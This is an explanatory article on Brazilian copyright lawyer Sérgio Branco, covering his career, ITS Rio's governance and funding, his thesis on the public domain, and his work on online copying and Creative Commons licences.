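# Sérgio Branco: Brazilian copyright scholar and co-founder of ITS Rio

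## Who is Sérgio Branco, and how did he come to lead ITS Rio?

Sérgio Vieira Branco Júnior, who publishes as Sérgio Branco, is a Brazilian lawyer and law professor who specialises in copyright. He co-founded the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), an independent non-profit that studies technology and public policy, and is one of its directors. He has written books on copying online, on the public domain (works that anyone may use without permission) and on Creative Commons licences, the standard public licences that rights holders use to permit certain uses in advance. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, heard him in September 2025 on the copyright rules in Brazil's proposed AI law because of this record and his position at an institute that regularly intervenes in Brazilian internet law.

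### The law he works in

Branco's master's degree and doctorate are both in civil law (*direito civil*), which in Brazil is the core of private law and covers contracts, property, family, inheritance, and liability for harm. In English, "civil law" often refers instead to the legal tradition of continental Europe and Latin America, as opposed to the common law of England and the United States. Copyright fits within *direito civil* because it is partly a kind of property and partly a set of personal rights, and civil lawyers need to know which of the two a person can sell.

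Under Brazil's Copyright Law (Law 9,610 of 1998), the author is the natural person who created the work, and initially holds both moral and economic rights. Moral rights protect the author's personal bond with the work, such as the right to be named and the right to object to changes, and the author cannot transfer them. Economic rights are the rights to authorise uses of the work and charge for them. The author can transfer these, and whoever owns them is the rights holder. If a songwriter assigns her economic rights to a music publisher, the publisher decides who may record the song and collects the fees, but the songwriter can still insist on being named.

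In *Direitos Autorais e Inteligência Artificial Generativa (PL 2.338/23)*, his slides for the Chamber hearing, Branco (2025) devoted one slide to a single line saying that "rights holder" is not a synonym for "author". The distinction matters because a law that orders payment to rights holders may leave authors with nothing, depending on the contracts they signed.

The same slides quote Article 29 of the statute, which sets the default rule that using a work requires the author's prior and express authorisation. The first use it lists is reproduction, in whole or in part. Read alone, the article would require a student to ask permission to copy out a paragraph. Limitations prevent this by allowing some uses of a protected work without permission, such as quoting a passage for study or criticism. The Brazilian statute describes these uses case by case. United States law also has some specific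 exceptions, but it adds fair use, a general test that courts can apply to uses legislators did not foresee.

### Training and posts

Branco took all three of his degrees, including his first degree in law, at the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ). He wrote his doctoral thesis on the public domain. ITS Rio's *Professores convidados* (2022), a list of teachers on a digital law course, also credits him with specialist study in intellectual property at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio (PUC-Rio) and postgraduate study in documentary film at Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private foundation with its own law school. The film course makes him easy to confuse with Sérgio Dias Branco, a Portuguese film scholar. One English biography calls both courses "extension courses", but Branco calls them postgraduate in his own Portuguese slides, which are the better guide.

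Branco's first long academic post was at FGV's law school in Rio, where he coordinated academic development in 2005 and was professor of civil law and intellectual property from 2006 to 2013. He was teaching before he finished his doctorate. An early biography from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists him as both a doctoral candidate and a member of the FGV faculty.

Branco's biographies differ about the 2005 job. WIPO places it in the postgraduate programme, whereas Berkman Klein Center's *Sérgio Branco*, a page that Harvard's internet research centre last updated in February 2018, places it in the undergraduate one. University of Geneva's *Sérgio Branco* has "Graduate Program", which seems to support WIPO's version but may be an overly literal translation of *graduação*, the Portuguese word for undergraduate study. His Portuguese biographies of 2020, 2022 and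 2025 omit the post, so they don't settle the question.

In 2006 Branco also held a senior legal post at the National Institute of Information Technology (ITI) in Brasília. The job had little to do with copyright. ITI is a federal agency under the Casa Civil, the president's chief-of-staff ministry. It is the root authority for ICP-Brasil, the national system of digital certificates, which let people sign documents electronically. A certifying body vouches for the person signing, and ITI vouches for the certifying body.

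His job title also varies between English sources. Branco was "Attorney in Chief" according to the Berkman Klein Center, "Legal Manager" according to the University of Geneva, and "General Attorney" according to both WIPO and *Sérgio Branco*, an author page on the British news and comment site openDemocracy. The original was probably some form of *procurador*, the title of a lawyer who represents a public body, followed by a word for "chief" or "general". That would make him head of the agency's legal office rather than an attorney general in the American sense, but the exact Portuguese title is uncertain.

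Branco kept some connection with FGV after 2013. ITS Rio's *Professores* (2020), an earlier list for the same digital law course, describes him as teaching civil law and intellectual property both at Ibmec, a private university, and on FGV's postgraduate programme. It also describes him as a guest professor on a doctoral programme in innovation, science, technology and law at the University of Montreal. Other biographies describe his Montreal role as a guest research post at the university's centre for public law, and he may well have held both. From 2023 to 2025 he was a senior research fellow and teacher at Sciences Po in Paris. ITS Rio had already taught a master's course on intellectual property with Sciences Po and UERJ in 2015.

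### From FGV to ITS Rio

ITS Rio began in 2013, the year Branco's FGV professorship ended. In September 2025, Branco said the institute had been working for twelve years, which is consistent with that date. Branco, Carlos Affonso Souza and Ronaldo Lemos each sign their essays in ITS Rio's *Relatório Anual 2016* (2017) as "founder and director".

The three had worked together before they founded the institute. Lemos writes in the report that it consolidated and extended more than ten years of their work. Souza dates the start of that work to 2003, about ten years before the institute was founded, and names copyright as their first subject. He says they learned from Creative Commons licences that protecting rights could go together with access to knowledge.

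Neither essay names FGV as the place where this happened or explains why the founders set up on their own, so the link to FGV rests on other evidence. FGV's law school has a Center for Technology and Society, CTS-FGV, which studies the legal, social and cultural effects of information technology, nearly the same field that ITS Rio later took up. Branco wrote a copyright textbook in an FGV series with Pedro Paranaguá, and their author notes, *Sobre os autores*, show that Paranaguá ran the centre's Brazilian programme on access to knowledge. Souza jokes that the group met "on the beach" and lists three seafront addresses in Rio, the second of which is Praia de Botafogo, where FGV has its headquarters. This evidence places Branco among the people around the centre but doesn't describe the move itself. ITS Rio did not absorb the centre, which still works on internet governance, data protection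 and AI.

### What the institute does

In August 2023 Branco wrote to the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, which coordinates the country's internet policy, to register ITS Rio as a voter in its elections. Branco Júnior (2023), in *Carta de Manifestação de Interesse*, described the institute's mission as making sure that Brazil and the Global South respond creatively and appropriately to digital technology, and that many people share the benefits. The institute publishes research, comments on bills and regulations, runs courses and holds free public debates.

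ITS Rio's best-known cause is the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 federal law that set out rights for internet users, including privacy and net neutrality. In his letter, Branco credits ITS Rio with active participation in every stage of the legislative process. This overstates the institute's role unless it includes the founders' earlier work, because ITS Rio was founded in 2013 and Souza's essay dates the idea for the law to some years before that. Souza more carefully writes that nobody is the author of the Marco Civil, and that he and his colleagues belong to the group that conceived it.

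In 2015 ITS Rio also opened Mudamos, a website where anyone could join structured debates on public policy. The first two debates covered political reform and public security. The site had more than 2,500 registrations in its first year, and the staff turned the comments into recommendations for public officials. In June 2015 the telecoms regulator, Anatel, was considering whether to block mobile phones that it had not certified. ITS Rio and the digital rights group Access Now filed a study opposing the block. They argued that checking each handset's identity number would require an immense database that could be used for mass surveillance, and that the block would cut off poorer Brazilians, many of whom reach the internet only by phone. Anatel replied that it was still studying the matter and would inform users before acting.

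Although Branco has spent his career on copyright, none of the nine projects described in ITS Rio's annual report is about it. Copyright appears instead among the institute's courses and publications. More recently, ITS Rio has published reports on AI, including lessons for Brazil from European regulation and a design for a Brazilian institute for AI safety and opportunities.

### Who pays for it

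ITS Rio's annual report lists Google Brasil, Facebook and the online marketplace Mercado Livre on a page headed "funders and partners", alongside the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, the World Bank and several universities. An institute that advises on internet law has an obvious problem of independence if it takes money from internet companies. However, the page gives no amounts and does not separate funders from organizations that only cooperated, so it does not show whether Google, for example, gave money.

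Even so, the potential conflicts of interest are easy to see. When Brazil suspended Facebook's messaging service WhatsApp in December 2015, journalists asked ITS Rio for expert comment, and the institute counted fifteen articles on the case in which it appeared. The Bitcoin exchange Mercado Bitcoin is on the same page of funders and partners, and ITS Rio ran a project throughout 2015 to explain Bitcoin to the public. The report gives no sign that either company influenced what the institute said, but a reader would want to know how much money was involved.

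ITS Rio's *ITS's Guidelines and Independence* (2017) responds to such doubts in general terms. No funder may provide more than 20% of the total budget, and supporters may not interfere in projects or results. Board members are unpaid, a separate board oversees the finances, and an international firm audits the accounts each year. According to the statement, course fees make up a growing share of income.

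The 20% rule is the one outsiders can partly test, because some foundations publish their grants. Luminate, a philanthropic organisation established by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, records three commitments in *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro (ITS) 2017 Grant* and the entries below it.

| Funder | Year | Amount (US$) | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminate | 2017 | 575,000 | 24 months | General funding, including work on blockchain, algorithmic accountability and open data |
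| Luminate | 2019 | 900,000 | 36 months | Democracy and technology, algorithmic accountability, disinformation |
| Luminate | 2021 | 80,000 | not given | Rapid response project |
| Rockefeller Foundation | 2023 | 167,900 | 12 months | Debate on technology and local values, especially in the Global South |

Spread evenly, the 2019 grant comes to $300,000 a year, so ITS Rio would have needed an annual budget of at least $1.5 million to stay within its own limit. That is plausible, since Lucido Data's *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade*, a page compiled from US tax filings, lists revenue of $2.1 million in 2023 and $3.1 million in 2024. These figures are only a rough guide, because they cover later years and the page also lists zero expenses, which cannot be right for a working institute. On the same figures, the Rockefeller Foundation grant is at most about 8% of a year's revenue. The known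 foundation grants therefore look compatible with the rule. There are no comparable public figures for the corporate contributions, which are the ones that bear on copyright and AI, where technology companies have a direct commercial interest.

### Branco's part in it

Branco signed the 2023 letter as *diretor presidente*, or president director, and as the institute's legal representative, which is the clearest evidence that he formally leads ITS Rio and is not just one of its three founders. He shares the running of the institute with several colleagues. Fabro Steibel, a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Leeds, is executive director. Lemos is chief scientist, and Celina Bottino, a human rights lawyer who once worked for Human Rights Watch, is a director. Souza, who teaches law at UERJ and PUC-Rio, is easy to confuse with Branco because both are directors and civil lawyers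 with UERJ doctorates.

Branco wrote a book explaining the Creative Commons licences, but Lemos directed the Creative Commons project in Brazil, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Ronaldo Lemos*. By 2020 Mariana Valente, a lawyer who directed a different research centre, InternetLab, was coordinating the Brazilian chapter. Lemos also sits on the Oversight Board that reviews content decisions at Meta, Facebook's parent company.

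Branco's subject, copyright, overlaps most directly with the institute's work in its teaching. Every year since 2014, ITS Rio has offered CopyrightX with UERJ and Harvard Law School. This twelve-week distance course covers US copyright law and includes live classes by the institute's staff. Branco and Lemos both have pages on the course's website. The 2015 edition ran from late January to late April, and later that year the institute added its own shorter course on copyright in a connected world.

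## What did he argue about the public domain?

Branco gave his fullest account of copyright in his doctoral thesis at UERJ, *O domínio público no direito autoral brasileiro* (Branco Júnior, 2011). He argued that the public domain has its own rules and purpose, and that lawyers had neglected it by looking only at when copyright terms end. Maria Celina Bodin de Moraes, a law professor at UERJ, supervised the thesis, and Branco published a book version the same year. Souza, who suggested the topic, and Lemos, who sat on the examining board, later became his colleagues at ITS Rio.

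*Fundamentos para o domínio público no direito autoral brasileiro* (Branco Júnior, 2011), an article in the journal *Liinc em Revista*, argues for having a public domain. Its author note describes him as a professor and researcher at CTS-FGV.

### Structure and function

The thesis opens with the case of Verena Kael, a documentary maker who in October 2009 asked the National Library in Rio for copies of two photographs that a local newspaper had published in 1937. The library charged R$2 a copy, but refused when it learned that she wanted them for a film. It would have supplied them for an academic work, but a member of staff said that for a film she needed permission from the company that had bought the defunct newspaper's archive. The company asked R$65 for each picture. Kael later learned that the copyright had expired, and after some negotiation the company gave her the copies free.

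Branco Júnior accepts that the library could charge for access. He objects that the library treated one use differently from another, when anyone may use a work in the public domain for almost any purpose, including profit.

Branco distinguishes between the "structure" and the "function" of the public domain. Its structure covers which works belong to it, when they enter it, and what people may do with them. Its function is its purpose, which he identifies as the country's social and cultural development. He takes these terms from Brazilian writing on property. Older scholars described only the owner's powers, while newer ones, relying on the 1988 Constitution, hold that the law protects ownership as long as the owner's use of it serves a purpose worth protecting. The last chapter of the thesis ends with the question of an individual right to the public domain.

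The public domain depends on more than the end of a copyright term. Economic rights end with the term, but some moral rights continue. Other works, such as statutes and court judgments, are free to use even though they never had a term. A free work can also be subject to claims outside copyright, for example from the owner of a painting's canvas or a person in a photograph.

### Why works should become free

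His social argument is that every author borrows. Shakespeare based *Measure for Measure* on a play about twenty-five years older, and Milton took *Paradise Lost* from the Old Testament. When a work enters the public domain, society gets back something it helped to make, and later authors can build on it without asking permission or paying.

Branco Júnior's economic argument is that exclusive rights, usually defended as an incentive to create, cannot encourage a dead author. Supporters of long terms answer that the rights also provide for the author's family, but he doubts that they often do, because most works stop earning early. He cites figures from the American scholars William Landes and Richard Posner. Between 1883 and 1964, when US copyright lasted 28 years unless renewed, holders renewed fewer than 11% of registrations, although renewal cost little. Of 10,027 books published in the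 United States in 1930, only 174 were still in print in 2001.

These figures are good evidence that long terms restrict many works without benefiting anyone, but weaker evidence about the few works that keep selling, which heirs and publishers fight over. One of his examples shows how the two groups can be confused. In 2010 Argentina extended the term for sound recordings from 50 to 70 years, partly because a 1961 album by the singer Mercedes Sosa was about to enter the public domain. According to press reports, the album had been out of catalogue for 48 years.

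Branco Júnior welcomes Brazil's 1983 repeal of a rule that charged for commercial use of works whose copyright had expired. He argues that there is no point in ending an exclusive right only to hand it to the state. Under the 1973 copyright statute, anyone using such a work for profit had to pay the National Copyright Council half of what the author would have received, or a tenth if the use was educational. Authors' societies have wanted charges like this so that free works do not undercut protected ones.

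### The basis in civil and constitutional law

Branco Júnior classifies works in the public domain as public goods for everyone's use, like rivers, roads and squares. The Civil Code divides all goods into private and public, and its public goods also include government offices and assets that the state can sell. Someone who takes a bucket of seawater owns that water, but everyone else can still use the sea. In the same way, someone who adapts a public domain novel gains rights in the adaptation, but anyone can still use the novel.

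The jurist Karin Grau-Kuntz, following the Portuguese scholar José de Oliveira Ascensão, objects even to the word "domain". In her view, nobody has dominion over these works, and the public has a shared liberty to use them. Branco Júnior agrees that the state does not own them in the ordinary sense and describes its role as administrative. Her account still seems to fit better, because the Civil Code defines public goods as those belonging to public bodies, and he writes later in the thesis that a work in the public domain belongs to no one. But his label helps explain why the state should look after these works and why nobody may make them private property again.

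He finds constitutional support in freedom of expression, the state's duty to guarantee access to culture, and the rule that property must serve a social function.

### How to count the term

Brazil's basic copyright term is the author's life plus 70 years, counted from 1 January of the year after the death. Mário de Andrade, the modernist author of *Macunaíma*, died in 1945, so the 70 years began on 1 January 1946 and his works entered the public domain on 1 January 2016. Under the previous statute's 60-year term, they would have entered it in 2006.

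The period is 70 years for other works as well, but it starts from different events:

| Work | The 70 years start on 1 January after |
|---|---|
| Most works | the author's death |
| Joint work whose parts cannot be separated | the death of the last surviving co-author |
| Anonymous or pseudonymous work | first publication |
| Photographs and films | first release to the public |
| Sound recordings | the recording |
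| Broadcasts | the transmission |

The copyright term for a photograph or film starts only when the work is released, so if nobody ever releases it, the term never starts. Branco Júnior proposes that Brazil follow many other countries and let such works enter the public domain if nobody publishes them within the legal period.

Works that contain other works are harder to deal with, because their copyrights can expire at different times. The singer Vicente Celestino wrote the song "O Ébrio" and starred in the 1946 film of the same name. The film entered the public domain in 2017, but Celestino died in 1968, so the song stays protected until 2039. Branco Júnior proposes that people may use the song as part of the film but may not extract it. He would also let people show a public domain film whose source novel is still protected. In the United States, rights holders have used a protected short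 story to stop television channels from showing *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose own copyright had lapsed.

A longer copyright term may or may not restore protection to works already in the public domain. The Portuguese poet Fernando Pessoa died in 1935, and his work had been in the public domain in Brazil for two years when the 1998 statute extended the term from 60 years after an author's death to 70. Article 112 of that statute kept his work in the public domain, but in Portugal it went back under copyright when European countries harmonised their terms.

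Kael's photographs are a harder case than they appear in the thesis. The 1973 statute protected a photograph for 60 years from its completion, so pictures from 1937 entered the public domain in January 1998, a month before Congress passed the new law. Article 112 of that law mentions only works whose term ran from the author's death. The argument that the photographs stayed in the public domain therefore depends on the more general principle that expired rights do not revive.

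### Which works enter

Under Article 45 of the Copyright Law, a work enters the public domain when its copyright term ends, its author dies without heirs, or its author is unknown. The article makes an exception for ethnic and traditional knowledge. Branco Júnior reads the rule on heirs broadly. He thinks that if an author's only heir dies ten years after the author, the work should enter the public domain at once, subject to any existing contracts.

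Brazilian copyright scholars disagree about what an "unknown" author is. João Henrique da Rocha Fragoso treats anonymous authors as unknown ones. Branco Júnior argues that this reading would make the statute contradict itself, because Article 43 protects anonymous works for 70 years. He defines an anonymous author as one who chose to hide their identity and an unknown author as one whose name has been lost.

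Brazilian scholars also disagree about folklore. João Carlos de Camargo Eboli argues that all of it is in the public domain. Fragoso makes an exception for the collective culture of indigenous peoples and of *quilombolas*, communities descended from people who escaped slavery, which he says others need permission to use. Branco Júnior largely agrees with Fragoso. He considers folklore generally free to use but would let the state intervene against abuse.

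He also argues that the list in Article 45 is incomplete. He adds works made before any copyright law existed, works from countries outside the copyright treaties, works that the law never protected, and works that the rights holder gives up. The French scholar Stéphanie Choisy would put never-protected works in a separate "common fund", since nobody ever had moral rights in them. Branco replies that the law treats both groups practically the same.

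In 2003, Brazil's National Press, which publishes the official gazettes, tried to forbid commercial copying of official acts. After criticism, it withdrew the ban and claimed copyright in the page layout instead. Branco Júnior rejects both claims because Brazilian copyright law excludes official texts and does not list layout among the things it protects.

### What remains of the author's rights

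When an author dies, four of the author's seven moral rights pass to the heirs: the rights to claim authorship, to have the author named, to keep a work unpublished, and to protect its integrity. Branco Júnior adds that heirs only exercise these rights on the author's behalf and do not acquire them. What happens after the copyright term ends differs for each right.

- **Authorship and name** last for ever. He regards them as part of a person's right to a name, and thinks the public also has an interest in knowing who made a work.
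- **Integrity** survives in part. Nobody can veto changes as such, because people could then never adapt a free work, but changes that harm the author's honour or reputation remain unlawful.
- **Non-publication** becomes a matter of balance. During the term the author's wishes bind the heirs. Later a court should weigh them against the time that has passed and the value of access.

Ascensão calls perpetual moral rights a "barbarity" because they could let distant heirs control works centuries later. Branco Júnior's scheme partly avoids this problem by keeping only the claims most closely tied to the author as a person.

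The statute leaves the defence of public domain works to "the state" without naming a body or a procedure. Branco proposes the *ação civil pública*, a lawsuit in the collective interest. Public prosecutors, public defenders, governments at every level and established heritage associations could bring one. The Ministry of Culture proposed the same solution in its 2010 draft reform of the Copyright Law. Heirs could still sue over the author's name or honour. Alexandre Dias Pereira reads a similar Portuguese provision as leaving such cases to the state alone.

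Branco Júnior would let the state require honest labelling of altered public domain works, but little else. In 2011 an American publisher planned an edition of *Huckleberry Finn* that replaced a racial slur with "slave" throughout. He argues that the publisher must tell readers about such a change, but that a state ban on altering public domain works would be censorship. This is hard to reconcile with his statement elsewhere that changes harmful to the work itself remain unlawful, since it is unclear who could stop them.

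### New claims over free works

Anyone who adapts or translates a public domain work gets copyright in the new version if it is original, but cannot stop others from making their own. Because originality is required, Branco Júnior holds that a faithful photograph of an old painting has no copyright, however much work it took. A US court had reached the same result in a dispute between the Bridgeman Art Library and the software company Corel, but he found no Brazilian ruling on the question. His reasoning would also apply to a museum's scans. He also regards technical locks that prevent copying of public domain works as generally abusive.

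The same test applies to books. New notes and illustrations are protected, but corrected spelling and a handsome layout are not. Antônio Chaves, a Brazilian copyright scholar, wanted publishers to have a right in their editions like the one record producers have in their recordings. Branco Júnior calls this inconceivable. If the two businesses are alike, he says, the law should take the right away from record producers. But he accepts that a copy so exact that buyers confuse it with the original edition may be unfair competition.

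His most far-reaching argument concerns privately owned paintings and sculptures. The owner keeps the object even after the image enters the public domain, and could lock it away. Branco Júnior argues that this would be an abuse of property, and that a court could order the owner to put a reproduction online or in a public place. The Copyright Law gives only the author a right of access to a rare original, so this argument relies almost entirely on the social function of property.

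Branco is more cautious about trademarks and portraits. Brazil's trademark office let a bakery register a Vermeer painting as a trademark for flour and pasta. He thinks the bakery may use the picture but should not be able to stop others from using it. Séverine Dusollier, who studied the public domain internationally, sees less harm in such trademarks because they restrict use only on particular goods.

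Using a public-domain portrait can conflict with the sitter's right to control their image. Branco Júnior says that this right should not stop a publisher from printing such a photograph in a book. He would even allow it in an advertisement that exploits the photograph and not the person in it, but he admits that the distinction is a fine one. In 2001 the Superior Court of Justice ruled against a bank that had advertised with a photograph of the bandits Lampião and Maria Bonita. The bank had failed to prove that the photograph was in the public domain, so the ruling did not settle whether an advertisement may use a public-domain portrait.

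### Giving up a work early

Branco Júnior uses the term "voluntary public domain" for a rights holder's decision to free a work before its copyright term ends. Article 45 does not mention early release, but he rejects reading its list as complete because the article has to be read together with the rest of the law. Early release can cover only economic rights, but it goes further than a typical Creative Commons licence, which leaves the copyright in place.

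Branco appears to have applied his argument to his own book, *O Dominio Publico no Direito Autoral Brasileiro*. According to its page on Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's sister site for free media, he released it into the public domain worldwide. A volunteer uploaded the file in 2019 and gave FGV's digital library as the source. The page does not reproduce a declaration by Branco, so it is second-hand evidence. The thesis has a narrower permission, which allows academic and scientific copying if the source is cited.

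In countries where an author cannot give up copyright, the notice on Wikimedia Commons instead grants everyone the right to use the book for any purpose without conditions. If Branco did grant that permission, Brazilian readers would be allowed to use the book even if a court rejected his view of Article 45. Volunteers at the Portuguese Wikisource, an online library of free texts, have used the file to set up a page-by-page edition.

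Branco has since explained the public domain to cultural institutions that want to open their collections online, in *Sérgio Branco, Director of the Institute for Technology and Society*, a contribution for the German cultural institute Goethe-Institut. These institutions face the same decision the National Library faced with Kael's photographs.

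## What did he argue about copying online and Creative Commons?

Before his thesis on works whose copyright has ended, Branco wrote about copying works online while they are still under copyright. He dates his first book, *Direitos autorais na internet e o uso de obras alheias* ("Copyright on the internet and the use of other people's works"), to 2006 and lists Lumen Juris of Rio as its publisher. In *O que é Creative Commons?*, Branco and Britto (2013) presented the standard public licence as one way around the problems he had raised. Walter Britto, listed as Walter Gaspar in one of Branco's later bibliographies, had worked on the Creative Commons project at FGV.

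### A law built around one author

According to ITS Rio's *Copyright on the Internet and the use of Third Party Works*, a short summary of the first book, Branco argues that copyright has passed from authors to producers, distributors and sellers. The law justifies copyright protection by pointing to the author's personal bond with the work, but when contracts transfer the copyright, the money goes to other people. He adds that people now rarely create works alone, citing blogs, social media, emails and file-sharing networks.

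Permission to rework a shared text becomes harder to get as more people contribute. If ten people have each added something original, an eleventh may need permission from all ten.

Branco considers three remedies. Courts could interpret the present law more generously, Congress could change it, or authors could license their works on new terms. Some Brazilian scholars, including Guilherme Carboni, argue that courts can excuse copying a whole work because copyright must serve a social function. But a court usually decides only after someone has taken the risk of copying, and a new statute may take years. Authors can start licensing at once, though this helps only with the works they choose to license.

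### Where the limitations fall short

In *What is Creative Commons?*, the English edition of the later book, Branco and Britto (2017) focus on three limitations in Article 46 of the Copyright Law, which cover private copying, quotation, and the use of existing material in a new work. All three generally allow only "short excerpts" or "passages", and the law defines neither term. Branco and Britto also object that the article allows copying works for blind readers but has no equivalent for deaf people.

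Article 46 lets a student make a single copy of a short excerpt from a library book if she makes it herself, for her own use and without seeking profit. If she photocopies a 30-page chapter herself, she meets the other conditions, but it is unclear whether 30 pages count as a short excerpt. If she pays a copy shop, it is also doubtful whether she made the copy herself. If she copies the whole book, she breaks the rule on a strict reading, even if the publisher stopped selling it years ago.

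A musician who puts a song on her website probably wants people to download it, but on a strict reading of the law, her fans still need her express permission to copy the whole song.

Branco and Britto doubt that an open test like American fair use would remove the uncertainty. They quote Ascensão, who prefers the American system because it can adapt, but they also retell a story from the American law professor Lawrence Lessig. In 1990 the documentary maker Jon Else filmed stagehands at an opera in San Francisco while *The Simpsons* played on a television in the corner. The cartoon was on screen for four and a half seconds. Its creator, Matt Groening, did not object, but the studio Fox asked for $10,000. Lessig considers the clip fair use, but Else replaced it, partly because Fox might have sued.

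The story is good evidence that a flexible rule is little help to someone who cannot afford a lawsuit. It is weaker support for licences, since Fox was very unlikely to offer *The Simpsons* under one. Limitations on copyright matter most when a rights holder refuses permission or asks too much, and a voluntary licence cannot replace them in those cases.

### How the licences work

Lessig founded Creative Commons in 2001 with Hal Abelson and Eric Eldred, and it issued its first licences in December 2002. The founders took the idea from free software, whose authors use their copyright to keep later versions open. Under a Creative Commons licence, the rights holder publishes the terms once, and anyone who follows them has the prior and express authorisation that Article 29 requires.

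The licences use four conditions:

- **Attribution (BY):** users must credit the author.
- **Non-commercial (NC):** users may not exploit the work commercially.
- **No derivatives (ND):** users may not make changed versions.
- **Share-alike (SA):** users may make changed versions, but must release them under the same licence.

All six standard licences require attribution. To choose among them, the rights holder answers two questions, one about commercial use and one about changes.

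| Licence | May others use the work commercially? | May others change it? |
|---|---|---|
| BY | Yes | Yes |
| BY-SA | Yes | Yes, under the same licence |
| BY-ND | Yes | No |
| BY-NC | No | Yes |
| BY-NC-SA | No | Yes, under the same licence |
| BY-NC-ND | No | No |

Each licence comes as a full legal text, a one-page summary and code that software can read. Creative Commons keeps no register of licensed works, so rights holders have to mark the works themselves.

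Suppose a composer posts her song under a BY-NC-SA licence. A guitarist can record a samba arrangement without asking her permission, as long as he credits her, doesn't use the arrangement commercially and releases it under the same licence. A singer can then add new lyrics to his arrangement if she credits both of them and keeps the licence. If a drinks company wants the singer's version for an advertisement, it needs permission from all three, because each has rights in part of the result. The composer can still sell her original song, since the non-commercial condition binds only the people who rely on her licence.

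If the guitarist sells his arrangement, his licence ends automatically. The singer keeps hers as long as she follows its terms, even though she got the song through him.

A licence cannot cover rights that belong to somebody else. Branco and Britto describe a photographer who put a picture of a 15-year-old girl on the photo-sharing site Flickr under the Creative Commons BY licence. An advertiser used it, and the girl's guardians sued both the advertiser and Creative Commons. The photographer could license his copyright but not the girl's right to control her image. The licence text gives users no guarantee that the work respects other people's rights.

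### Their place in Brazilian law

Brazil was the third country to adopt the licences, after Japan and Finland. Lemos and his colleagues spent about a year adapting them to Brazilian law, with a public mailing list and meetings held by the national intellectual property association. They launched the licences in June 2004 at a free software conference in Porto Alegre, where Gilberto Gil, a musician who was then minister of culture, performed. Branco later helped adapt version 3.0, which came out in January 2010, so in the book he is defending licences he had worked on.

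By 2017 the project's management had changed. In his preface to the 2013 edition, Lemos places the project at FGV's Center for Technology and Society. In the English edition he describes it as run jointly by ITS Rio and FGV.

Branco and Britto's legal argument starts from the view that an assignment transfers economic rights permanently, whereas a licence only permits use. The Civil Code does not list public licences among its types of contract, but Article 425 lets people create new types if they respect the code's general rules, such as good faith. Creative Commons therefore needs no special statute in Brazil.

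The classification matters because Article 49 of the Copyright Law restricts assignments. Unless the contract provides otherwise, an assignment applies only in the country where the parties signed it, and it covers only forms of use that already exist. A Creative Commons licence applies worldwide and extends to media "hereafter devised". If the law treats it as a licence rather than an assignment, those restrictions do not apply directly. Some risk remains because Article 4 requires courts to read copyright contracts narrowly, and a judge might not accept that a composer had agreed to the use of a technology that did not yet exist.

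Branco and Britto also consider CC0, a separate tool for giving up all rights in a work. They think it is valid in Brazil for economic rights, but users would still have to name the author.

### The study for CAPES and UNESCO

The case for open licences is easier to make in public education, because taxpayers have already paid for the material. In June 2011 the city of São Paulo's education department put its teaching materials under a Creative Commons BY-NC-SA licence after other cities asked to use them. Poorer municipalities could then adapt the materials and spend their money on something else.

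Branco addressed the subject in a study for UNESCO and CAPES, a federal agency responsible for postgraduate education and schoolteacher training. His brief for *Análise da lei de direitos autorais brasileira* (Branco Júnior, 2014) was to analyse Brazilian scholarship and court decisions on open licences, examine how copyright affects educational materials made by public bodies, and gather information on open digital repositories.

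His main finding is that the limitations in the Copyright Law are too narrow to secure the right to education. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises that right, and Branco Júnior argues that people cannot exercise it without access to texts, music and films. He calls it reactionary to think that education still involves only books and handouts. Price, law and technology can block access, and he regards the present structure of copyright as a serious risk to education. To reduce the harm, he suggests using contracts, including public licences such as those of Creative Commons.

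He also quotes the Argentine lawyer Emilio García Méndez, who considers education as absolute a priority as abolishing slavery or torture. That is a strong reason for the state to guarantee access, but it does not settle who should pay textbook authors. Licensing material the state has already bought avoids that question, but wider copyright limitations on commercial textbooks would raise it.

The study is largely a synthesis. Branco Júnior acknowledges reusing passages from his three books on internet uses, the public domain and Creative Commons, and from a 2007 article on copyright and education. According to ITS Rio's *Copyright in Brazil*, the study also provides data on repositories and open licences, but the study's table of contents has no chapter on repositories. The contract called for three more documents, which may contain some of that work.

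### The dispute over open licensing

Branco and Britto answer a series of objections to Creative Commons but name few of the people who made them. The clearest official opposition came from Ana de Hollanda, who became minister of culture in January 2011. Under Gil and his successor, Juca Ferreira, the ministry had used a Creative Commons licence on its website. De Hollanda replaced it with a sentence allowing people to reproduce the ministry's content if they cited the source.

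Branco and Britto argue that the novelty of Creative Commons is its standard wording, replying to critics who said it added nothing because authors had always been free to license their works. They use the ministry's sentence as an example, asking whether "reproduced" would let someone publish a ministry text on another website. That worry seems a little overdone, since copying a text in full is reproduction in any ordinary sense. The bigger gap was that the sentence did not mention changes, so readers could not tell whether translations were allowed. The ministry later barred commercial use but still did not clarify this.

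Critics also said that authors who use Creative Commons licences can no longer earn money from their works. Branco and Britto answer that the author remains free to sell the work, and that a non-commercial licence stops competitors from selling it. Authors can lose far more control by assigning their rights. The singers Roberto Carlos and Erasmo Carlos had to fight the record company EMI in court to recover rights in their own songs.

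Their own book is an example of both the method and its difficulties. FGV sold it and paid them a share, while its BY-NC-SA licence let readers copy it free for non-commercial purposes. But the page before the licence in the 2013 edition carries the publisher's usual notice reserving all rights, so a reader who saw only the notice would think copying was forbidden.

Another version of the objection is that free works enrich companies like Google and Facebook while their creators earn nothing. Branco and Britto reply that many people create for reasons other than money, and that the platforms give them an audience. Their reply is convincing for amateurs and salaried academics, but less so for professional musicians or photographers, who may lose paid work when clients can find something similar for free. They also list Google among Creative Commons' largest corporate donors, at $50,000 or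 more over five years, which gives the critics some reason for suspicion.

ECAD, Brazil's central office for music royalties, collects payment when songs are played in public. A composer who uses the Creative Commons BY licence gives up those royalties, so ECAD cannot charge a bar for playing the song. It can still charge the bar for other songs, but it has to know which ones are exempt. If many composers used the licence, ECAD would have a smaller repertoire to bargain with, which could hurt members who depend on it. Branco and Britto stress that nobody has to use the licences. That protects the composer who makes the choice, but not ECAD's other members.

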